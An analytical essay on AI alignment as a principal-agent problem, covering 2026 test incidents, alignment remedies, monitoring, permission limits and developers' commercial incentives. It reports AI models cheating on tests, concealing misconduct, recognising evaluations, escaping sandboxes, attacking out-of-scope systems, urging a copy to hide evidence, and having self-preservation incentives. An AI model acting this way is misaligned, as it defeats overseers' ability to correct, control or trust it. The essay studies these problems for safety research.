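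Test conditions can make departures from instructions look more or less common than they are. Testers switch off safeguards and set offensive tasks to find out the worst a model could do. In one AISI evaluation, according to OpenAI, the agents had live internet access and the model's cyber filters were off. The evaluation led to 19 reported events, two of them involving Sol. The instructions named several systems as out of scope, so the agents weren't simply confused about where they could go. But ordinary customers would rarely recreate these conditions, so the rates are probably higher than in normal use.

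Other features of testing make models look better than they are. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Greenblatt adds that misconduct is most common near the limit of what a model can do. If a developer tests each new model on the same tasks, measured misconduct will fall as the tasks become easy, even if the models behave just as badly on the harder work that customers now give them.

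Developers' reports on their own models may also be too reassuring. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much worse behaved than their system cards had led him to expect. He attributes this partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic relying too heavily on its own measures, and he suspects that commercial incentives may have contributed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits but argues that it is sometimes more reassuring than the evidence justifies. Neither Greenblatt's account nor the LessWrong critique shows that the models are unsafe.

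Outside testers depend on developers too. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post on Sol before publication. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover only confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR found the misconduct it saw in Sol partly reassuring, because Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, OpenAI's monitoring caught it, and OpenAI told METR. METR thinks the same monitoring would probably catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. It also says it might become more worried if future models showed far less misconduct, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

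METR's point is reasonable, even if it can sound as though any result would count as evidence of danger. When detected misconduct falls, models may be misbehaving less or hiding it better, and a count of incidents doesn't show which. Concealment is a plausible explanation, since one of the incidents OpenAI reported involved a model that tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI's figure of 0 percent for Astra is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI says its results underline the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning.

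Dung's inference would be much stronger if investigators knew why the present cases happened. Behaviour caused by a fault in one benchmark may disappear when someone fixes the fault, but a habit that training rewards on every hard-to-check task will probably persist in more capable models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would fix the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. For its own inquiry into the July attack, three people had six days on OpenAI's premises.

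## What narrows the gap between stated and actual goals

The argument is that AI is dangerous unless someone makes a specific effort to prevent it, but this leaves open what the effort would be. The options for managing human agents are familiar, and AI developers have a version of each.

| Remedy | With people | With AI systems | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better measures | Making installers replace badly fitted glass | Tests and rewards that cover more of the intended goal | Mainly the specification gap |
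| Shared norms | Conscience, professional standards | Training on written principles and examples | Both gaps, if the system gives the norms weight |
| Selection | References, trial periods | Tests before release | The motivation gap |
| Monitoring | Supervisors, audits | People or other AI systems that read a system's reasoning and check its actions | The motivation gap |
| Limits on delegation | Spending limits, second signatures | Permissions, isolation, human approval | The harm either gap can do |

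Most of these measures require the principal to know roughly what might go wrong, so they are hardest to use when the agent understands the work better than she does.

### Better measures

Developers can now reduce an alignment failure with fairly little compute once there is a good test for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures that already had public tests, including flattery, deception, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model, tried them, and built on one another's results. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on a single chip.

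The agents' score made it hard to do well by improving one thing at the expense of another, which is the danger in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. Three to five tests measured each failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how far training had moved the model from its original score toward a perfect score, as a fraction of the full distance, and took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80 percent of the distance on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 percent but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, and kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents.

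On the hidden tests, the leading method beat the original model for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in open-ended conversations in which another AI probed for the failure. They didn't carry over when the agents had only one test, so using varied measures seems to matter a good deal.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven failures the researchers worked on. The comparison favored the AI, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's winning method was the best of roughly 150. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a developer could afford many more attempts by agents.

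These fixes were partial. In comparisons on flattery, for example, the full system closed only 23 to 29 percent of the distance to a perfect score. A more realistic trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to retrain an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and only 2,400 training examples, the model scored 65 percent in an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

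All this depends on someone noticing the failure and building a test for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work on when a failure is new, or was too minor in weaker models to measure. Some failures may also appear only in work that lasts for days, where each attempted fix would take far longer than half an hour. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

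The automated researchers also had a motivation gap. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

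Honest mistakes could be harder to deal with. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets sabotage aside and considers research tasks where people can't easily tell good work from bad. On such tasks, automated researchers could produce convincing results with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. The developer would be confident in a system she had failed to align. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures that a test could score.

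Ordinary product development should produce many better measures, because companies want to fix what customers complain about. It is less likely to produce them for flattery, which customers may enjoy, or for failures that have not happened yet.

### Changing the instruction to fit the measure

Sometimes a developer knows that her measure is faulty but can't afford a better one. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried keeping the faulty measure and changing the instruction to match it. In one experiment, they trained a model on programming answers that cheated by returning the exact value a visible test expected. They added an instruction to each training problem to write code that would pass this test and fail on other inputs. After training, they removed the instruction. The model then cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than one trained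 on the same answers with an ordinary instruction.

The idea is that a model that cheats under an ordinary instruction learns to depart from what it is asked to do. If the instruction asks for the cheating, the model is obeying, so it should learn less about disobeying. Asking for the cheating requires little more than writing a sentence, and it reduced unwanted behaviour in all four settings that Wichers and colleagues tried, including flattery and abusive replies.

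The choice of instruction matters, however. Instructions unrelated to the fault helped little. In the flattery experiment, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best brought out the bad behaviour before training were usually the best at preventing it afterwards. Developers can use this to choose between instructions, but only if they know which behaviour they are worried about.

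Anthropic used the same approach in the 2025 experiment in which learning to cheat led a model to sabotage safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, have since independently repeated the main result. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. The models that learned to cheat then behaved worse on evaluations of other behavior, one of which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat under an instruction calling it acceptable scored about as well on these evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat, though they still cheated. Jose and Stastny also report that another team found no measurable benefit from this approach on the models it tested.

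Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the damage may be hidden instead of prevented. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for false answers. When they later repeated that instruction and asked about other subjects, 11.6 percent of the model's answers were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, and 21.6 percent if another model had written them. The first setup is closer to how developers train models with rewards. In some other experiments, harmless instructions that merely resembled the original one had a similar effect.

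Dubiński and colleagues still think the method may be worth using, because it often removes the bad behaviour in ordinary conditions. Anthropic has already used it to train its products. Companies have a commercial reason to use it, since customers don't want programs that only pass the tests, and the cost is trivial. But all the evidence for it comes from faults that the researchers chose in advance.

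### Shared norms

People can judge whether an action is appropriate even when no rule mentions it. Stanczak and colleagues call this ability normative competence and suggest ways to improve it in language models, such as training them on collections of social norms and updating them as norms change. Some developers already train models to apply a written set of principles, a method called constitutional AI.

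A product works better if it accounts for what users leave unsaid, so companies will probably teach their models a good deal about norms whether or not they care about safety. This helps with the specification gap, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal also requires the system to give those norms weight when it decides what to do.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, taught models to reason about written principles against covert action before doing a task. Covert action included secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 kinds of evaluation that differed from the training, the rate of covert action by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

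This large improvement carried over to situations the training hadn't covered. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the evaluations as tests, and they acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested. Part of the fall may therefore have come from models behaving well because they recognised a test, and the rate among a developer's customers might be higher than 0.4 percent.

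Asking a model what it believes isn't enough to establish its actual goals either. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny tested whether they could stop cheating from spreading without adding an instruction during the later training. They first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The model appeared to accept this view. It endorsed it when questioned directly, defended it in debate and applied it to related problems.

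The researchers then rewarded the model for cheating, and it became misaligned anyway. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs in which the model cheated without having seen the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents had strengthened the model's association between cheating and bad behaviour, even though they presented cheating favourably.

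When the researchers used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views, which the model had no previous reason to connect, later training did produce those views. Documents may therefore work better for forming a new association than for overriding an old one. But the models seemed to have learned what the documents taught in both cases, so a developer couldn't have told from their answers which training would work. The tests covered one model and a few training runs, and larger efforts might do better.

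### Selection

Employers try to avoid hiring people who would betray them. Similarly, AI developers can test a model before release and hold it back or retrain it if it does badly.

Rauba and colleagues compare the problem to buying a used car. The seller knows whether the car is good, but the buyer doesn't. A warranty helps because it costs more to offer on a bad car than on a good one, so only sellers with good cars find it worthwhile. A safety test can serve the same purpose if it is harder for a misaligned model to pass than for an aligned one. But a misaligned model that can recognise the test may have no difficulty passing it.

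A model can also pass a test without trying to deceive anyone, because the test doesn't include the situation in which the model misbehaves. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes and contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer to general questions from a standard test of misalignment. But when they changed one of these questions, from a user bored on a road trip, so that the user was on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

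Further training can make the problem harder to find. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, which also made it behave badly in ordinary conversation. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It appeared aligned on the standard questions, but 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned when they asked for answers in a format that resembled computer code. A tester who asked 100 questions this way would still have about a two in three chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

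These were artificial cases, since the researchers supplied the poisoned data and the insecure code. Developers don't normally train on such material deliberately, but faulty examples can get into a very large dataset by accident. The good examples may then hide the bad behaviour without removing it.

OpenAI's comparison of its two recent models shows selection working against a failure that testers already knew about. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task, much like the ones that prompted the attack. Astra never went beyond its authorised target in this test, but in AISI's simulation it completed attacks nobody had requested.

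Companies would test their models even if they had no interest in safety, because they need to know what they are selling. They would have less reason to search for rare failures with unknown triggers. Such a search could continue indefinitely, and failures could still exist even if it found none.

### Monitoring

Developers can watch for misbehaviour after release to catch faults that testers missed. They have one advantage over employers, which is that many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. A developer can have another model read it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's monitoring caught Sol's cheating this way while METR was testing the model.

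Its successor's reasoning is harder to use. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, explains that this means Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. It doesn't mean that Astra misbehaves more.

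OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that told the model to try, and that it has seen no sign of Astra hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. If Astra misbehaves less than Sol, as OpenAI's other tests suggest, the loss of monitoring matters less. But monitoring is one of the main ways to find out whether those tests are right, so losing it leaves a developer less protected if her tests are misleading.

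Product development may make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a more efficient design that runs the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several alarmed safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

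OpenAI says keeping chains of thought monitorable is a core goal of its research. This counts as a specific effort in the argument's sense, because a company that cared only about speed and cost would have little reason to give up a more efficient design.

Even a readable chain of thought is limited evidence, since it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Reading it also takes time. Rauba and colleagues note that if checking a piece of work takes longer than doing it, a principal gains little by delegating. She can use another AI system to check, but that system may lose track of details in a long record and, like her, it has difficulty checking computations that neither model writes down.

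A principal can compensate for weak monitors by using several. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), a proposal for managing AI assistants that work for the same person over a long period, calculates that if three independent checks each catch 60 percent of false reports, a false report has a 6.4 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) of escaping all three. But it is hard to make the checks independent. If all three monitors were copies of one model and missed the same 40 percent, using three would be no better than using one.

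### Limits on what is delegated

A principal who can't be sure of an agent's motives can still limit the harm the agent could do. Su proposes a ladder of permissions for AI assistants. A new assistant can read files and email but change nothing. After its work has passed checks, it may draft documents, then send messages, and then run programs and use paid services. At the top level it may spend money, delete things or sign agreements, but only if the principal approves each action. A confirmed incident moves the assistant down the ladder.

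Some products already have graded permissions, and Su mentions Meta's Muse as an example. Customers want them, since few people would give a new assistant free use of their bank account. But they also want to get work done without approving every step. Su expects that pressure to release products will lower the standards for promotion to higher permission levels over time.

Restricting an AI's permissions can make it much less useful. In Su's computer simulation of an assistant handling 3,000 tasks, fixing its permissions at the middle level reduced the share of tasks it completed from 81 to 66 percent. The value it produced per unit of cost fell by almost half. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the reason for the loss applies more generally. The assistant could no longer do some of the most valuable tasks because they required more authority.

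Limits can protect against failures nobody has thought of. An assistant that can't send email can't send a harmful one, whatever its reason for wanting to. But a capable agent may find faults in the limits before people do, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they found a way to communicate despite their isolation. Human approval has a similar weakness. It works well for a payment to an unknown account, but less well for a change to a program the approver doesn't understand.

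### Giving agents an incentive

Su also proposes giving the agent a stake in the result, which is the main remedy in contract theory. An assistant whose work passed checks would get more computing time and more authority, and would be kept in use longer. Su argues that AI systems' behaviour might respond to such rewards as if they had needs or feelings, without claiming that they have them.

So far there is little sign that incentives would narrow the gap for AI. Su gave two language models 60 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings, in four arrangements. In some, Su told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. In the cheaper arrangement, this changed the success rate from 90 to 87 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. A second change sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with more time to think, checked every answer and allowed a second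 attempt. This raised the success rate to 100 percent, at nearly five times the cost.

The second result supports spending more on difficult work, but it isn't evidence about incentives, because a stronger model with a second attempt would do better with or without an incentive. The models also did perfectly on three of the four kinds of task under every arrangement, so the promise of a bonus could hardly have improved the results.

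The proposal would therefore require agents that respond more strongly to the prospect of continuing to operate. Su warns that this would create a new danger, because whatever makes continued operation valuable to an agent "also makes termination costly to it".

Su's theory helps explain why an agent's reason to work can't be separated from its reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent gains 5 from each task if it makes an effort and 8 if it shirks, but shirking ends the arrangement. If it cares half as much about each task as about the one before, honest work is worth 10 to it, with 5 from today's task and 5 from all later ones. Since 10 is more than 8, it works. But it would also lose that future 5 if its principal switched it off, so it would give up anything worth less than 5 to prevent this. If it cared 90 percent as much about each task as about the one before, its future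 would be worth 45. It would then have a much stronger reason to work and an equally strong reason to avoid being switched off.

Su suggests giving new agents little authority, auditing them unpredictably, and letting the principal wipe an agent's record and start again without asking it. These precautions would help while the agent was weak. An agent with enough authority to prevent a reset would have a reason to do so, much as the ablest vizier has the most to gain from removing the ruler who could punish him. Su also accepts that the scheme does nothing to correct what the principal measures. If the principal rewards the wrong thing, an agent that responds to incentives will pursue it more effectively.

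Su's simulation suggests that designers might be able to leave out the dangerous part of an agent's incentives, the value of a longer future. Removing it lowered the return on cost by only 0.1 percent and had no visible effect on how often the agent succeeded or cheated. Su explains that the simulation's other rewards and checks were already strong enough, and that a longer future would matter more if checks were weaker. But weak checks would also make it harder for a principal to notice that an agent had begun to protect itself.

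## What "by default" assumes about developers

Every remedy for misalignment takes time or money, so whether AI is dangerous by default depends partly on how much effort developers would put into safety anyway. "By default" can describe at least three situations. Developers might make no safety effort, only the effort that helps them sell products and avoid lawsuits, or the effort they make now, which also reflects their own convictions, public pressure and the law. Even if AI would be a disaster if nobody tried to make it safe, it might not be one when companies need to please their customers.

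### If nobody tried

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* argues that disaster is likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)". Karnofsky assumes that developers train very powerful systems by trial and error, much as they do today, and keep pushing them to be more autonomous and ambitious. He also assumes that developers race ahead without trying to prevent the problems he describes. He starts from this last assumption because it helps to know what a countermeasure would have to prevent, and he plans to relax it in later essays. But he fears it may be partly true, since the risks may not be obvious and the commercial pressure could be enormous.

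On those terms his conclusion is fairly easy to accept, at least for systems as capable as the ones he imagines. But an airliner that nobody had tried to make safe would be deadly too, which tells us very little about the risk of flying. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to die in crashes all the time. Anyone who thinks AI will be different needs to explain why people would use systems that aren't safe.

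Carlsmith's explanation is the premise that AI systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive enough to deploy anyway. He is considering systems that can make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at tasks such as scientific research or political strategy.

The size of that difference matters a great deal. Suppose a company can build an attractive but unsafe system for $10 billion. If a safe one costs $11 billion, most companies would probably pay the extra, and a government could force the rest to do so without much damage to the industry. If a safe one costs $50 billion, a careful company may not survive against careless rivals. Writers on AI call the extra cost an alignment tax.

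Carlsmith gave his premise a 40 percent chance of being true by 2070, assuming that such systems were possible and that people had strong incentives to build them. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he thought this might not be so hard. Training that strongly penalised visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should reveal many of the remaining problems.

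If the premise was true, Carlsmith thought there was a 65 percent chance of more than a trillion dollars of damage, and a 40 percent chance that damage on this scale would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Combined with his probability for the premise, these figures give a 26 percent chance of trillion-dollar damage and about a 10 percent chance of disempowerment, once the systems are possible and people want to build them. He called his numbers unstable, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate of an existential catastrophe from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. His figures describe the world he expected, in which people do make some effort. The resulting chances of severe harm are alarming, but well below 50 percent.

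### What customers pay for

A system that ignores its user is a bad product, so companies have a reason to fix it whether or not they care about safety. Carlsmith writes that if developers can't give a house-cleaning robot the right goals, we should expect them to have trouble selling such robots, and shouldn't expect to see lots of robots killing people's cats. He thinks self-driving cars will be quite safe by the time they are common, and perhaps too safe, because they could have replaced human drivers sooner. Companies can also lose a lot of money by selling dangerous products. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

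Much of the work that makes AI safer also makes it more useful. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, note that developers have used training on human ratings both to improve models' summaries and to make them decline harmful requests. A company that has developed this training method for summaries can also use it for refusals.

According to Todd, the AI scientist Yann LeCun sees making AI follow instructions and uphold human values as an ordinary engineering problem that people will eventually solve. Others, often at AI companies, also expect to deal with these concerns in the normal course of building products. They point out that current systems do what people want most of the time and developers have already reduced many kinds of bad behaviour.

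The record of other industries gives this view limited support. Carlsmith observes that drug companies compete hard without a race to the bottom on safety, and suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may be the reason. But regulation and liability come from governments. If medicines are safe largely because a regulator can refuse to approve them, their safety is poor evidence of what companies would do without one. For AI to become safe in the same way, a regulator would have to be involved.

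Todd accepts that most new technologies start out dangerous and improve as people respond to mistakes, but he thinks powerful autonomous AI would be much harder to withdraw after a mistake. A company can ground its aircraft while it looks for a fault, but it may not be able to recall an AI system that has copied itself to computers the company doesn't control.

Customers can reward safety only if they can see it. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and spent the next sixteen hours describing sexual assault fantasies about public figures. Such a public fault is hard for any company to ignore. The same year, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for feedback on her essays, and it praised them lavishly. Later in the conversation it emerged that the model couldn't open them. A writer who left after the praise would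 have been satisfied, unaware that the model hadn't read her work.

Developers have a similar difficulty. Guest and colleagues argue that user reports and standard tests quickly show whether a system has become more useful, but that large-scale risks may depend on rare circumstances that developers can't easily reproduce before release.

Karnofsky imagines an assistant that sends deceptive emails when somebody asks it to find a good television at a good price. He expects the company to notice and stop this, but he worries that it will stop only the deception it detects. Retraining might teach the assistant to avoid getting caught, and the company will tend to withdraw the versions that misbehave openly and keep the ones that hide their misbehavior better.

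Suppose a system has 100 dangerous habits, of which testers and customers can spot 80. The company removes nine in ten of those, leaving 8 visible habits and 20 hidden ones. The system now looks ten times safer, although 28 of the 100 habits remain. The work has still done a lot of good, and the hidden habits are no worse than before. Karnofsky also claims that retraining can make a system better at hiding, but that would need separate evidence. Even without that effect, the company now has much less commercial reason to keep looking for dangerous habits.

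### Safe enough to sell

A company may also know about a risk but have little reason to reduce it, because other people would bear most of the harm. Guest and colleagues think AI developers may capture much of the value their systems create without bearing a matching share of the damage from a catastrophe, though they haven't tried to measure that share.

They call one consequence the dangerous valley. If a system is very unsafe, its developer doesn't release it, since a catastrophe would be bad for the developer too. If it is very safe, everybody can gain from its release. In between, a system can be safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit.

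Suppose a release would earn a developer $10 billion and be worth another $20 billion to its customers. A catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, including all $500 billion the developer has.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's average gain from release | Average gain to everybody, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | −$15 billion | −$470 billion |
| 1 percent | +$5 billion | −$70 billion |
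| 0.1 percent | +$9.5 billion | +$20 billion |

With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the developer doesn't release the system and nobody suffers. If safety work lowers the chance to 1 percent, the developer releases it, which leaves the world worse off. Lowering the chance further to 0.1 percent would be worth $90 billion to the world but only $4.5 billion to the developer. If the extra work costs $6 billion, a developer interested only in money won't do it. Commercial incentives can therefore lead a developer to make a system safe enough to release profitably, but still so risky that the world would be better off without the release.

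The developer in this example, like an agent with no savings, can't pay for the worst losses, so making it legally liable for all the damage would achieve little. Guest and colleagues instead suggest licences, which would let a regulator block a release that posed more risk than society would accept. They also suggest a "windfall clause", under which developers would redistribute profits above some very high level. If the clause took $6 billion of the $10 billion in the example, the developer would release the system only if the chance of catastrophe was below 0.8 percent, instead of 2 percent. That threshold would still be too high for society, which gains from a release only if the chance is below 0.3 percent.

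The example assumes the developer knows the chance of catastrophe. Guest and colleagues add that a developer who underestimates it could enter the valley by mistake, and that regulators can make the same error. They still think work on alignment is extremely valuable, as long as somebody makes sure it doesn't stop halfway.

A large enough catastrophe would also harm the people who run AI companies. Carlsmith thinks this is an important difference from climate change, where the harm to each polluter is usually small and delayed. But any single release may add only a little to the total risk, and he notes that people have often been willing to risk their lives for power, national strength or a scientific discovery.

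Competition discourages caution. A company that would spend longer on safety with a secure lead may hurry when a rival is close behind, which gives the rival a reason to hurry too. Todd points out that chips a company uses for alignment research are not available for making its systems more capable. He quotes Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying he would rather risk "misspending a couple of hundred billion" than be late to superintelligence.

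Even a danger that everybody can see may not stop people. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees far cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food for designing vaccines and business strategies. The chimpanzees don't care about helping and would seize power if it got them more food. During a pandemic, people would face strong pressure to use them, and companies and politicians who refused would lose to those who didn't. He expects useful AI systems to tempt people in the same way. The more people who can release such systems, the more likely at least one of those people will be reckless.

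### Developers as agents of the public

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two agency problems in creating advanced AI, one between the sponsor who wants a system built and the developer who builds it, and another between the developer and the system. An AI company's most obvious sponsors are its investors, but the public is also a principal in a looser sense, because it bears much of the risk and relies on developers to manage that risk.

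LaCroix gives the example of software that predicts crime from biased arrest records. The communities it affects most have the least opportunity to correct it, even if it does exactly what the police want. He concludes that alignment is a question of governance, which involves deciding how well aligned a system must be, for whom, and what may be sacrificed to achieve it.

The public is in a weak position as a principal because it didn't choose the developers, has no contract with them, and can't see most of what they do. So it must judge much of their safety work by appearances. Guest and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which a developer does work that makes it look responsible without reducing the risk much. Safety-washing has the same cause as language models reporting unfinished work as complete.

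Developers' views about where AI should lead may also differ from the public's. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) calls this thinking hotly contested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI and has objected to the reporting. If the report is accurate, those employees may care less about preventing a loss of human control than most voters would want them to.

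Solving one of Bostrom's problems doesn't solve the other. A well-meaning developer may still fail to control its system. A totalitarian government with perfectly obedient systems could use them for mass surveillance and to entrench its power, which Guest and colleagues call the bad principal problem. Technical remedies for misalignment address the relation between developer and system, but whether anyone uses them when they cost more than they earn depends on the relation between the developer and everyone else.

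### What developers did in 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence of how much effort developers make and why. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. A few weeks before the pause, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Lotz, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

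These delays are evidence against the assumption that developers will make no effort, and they partly support LeCun's view, since a company found serious faults and gave up time to work on them. But both delays followed an incident, and the measures OpenAI took in August didn't prevent the September incident.

Carlsmith had expected weaker systems to give "warning shots" and alarming failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. People have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to a large fall in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Carlsmith suspects the fall did more harm than good. If so, the strength of a reaction may depend more on how frightening an incident is than on how much danger remains. He also says correction might fail with AI if capabilities advance too quickly for people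 to learn from each failure, safe methods cost too much to compete, or systems behave well until misbehaving is worth the risk.

If effort depends on incidents, it also matters which faults a company removes. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was blatantly misaligned, although Microsoft could apparently have used existing methods to make it less so. Guest and colleagues suggest that this failure may have been good for the world, because it made more people aware of alignment problems without causing much harm. Commercial pressure makes such warnings less likely, since a company has most reason to fix the faults that embarrass it.

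Anthropic's behaviour in November is better evidence that a developer will act without an incident of its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up about half of it.

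UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, besides accepting the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

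Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. If the company trained three such models a year, the waits would total six weeks.

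These measures go further than one would expect from a company that cared only about its next product, but some of them also make commercial sense. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing on 19 November, and a company with so much to lose has good reason to avoid a scandal or the theft of its most valuable asset. It also acted after months of calls for slower development and soon after OpenAI's public failures. We can't tell whether it would have done the same without them.

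Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough. He wants a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Independent experts would have the same access as employees, to check whether a company was following its own security rules. In contract theory's terms, he wants the public to monitor its agents and be able to overrule them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called on the same day for shared safety standards and for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

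Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors, which helps explain why they would ask for a law that imposes the same delay on everyone. Their proposals may also be partly self-interested, since established companies can benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford. But the proposals suggest that the people who know the commercial pressures best don't expect the market to provide enough safety by itself.

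In early December these were still proposals. American states had led the way on regulation, while politicians in Washington argued over whether federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

The events of 2026 show that developers will make costly efforts, but mostly after incidents or under pressure. Anthropic's delay is a partial exception, though its hardest test is still to come. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. By then it will know whether its competitors used the six weeks to catch up.
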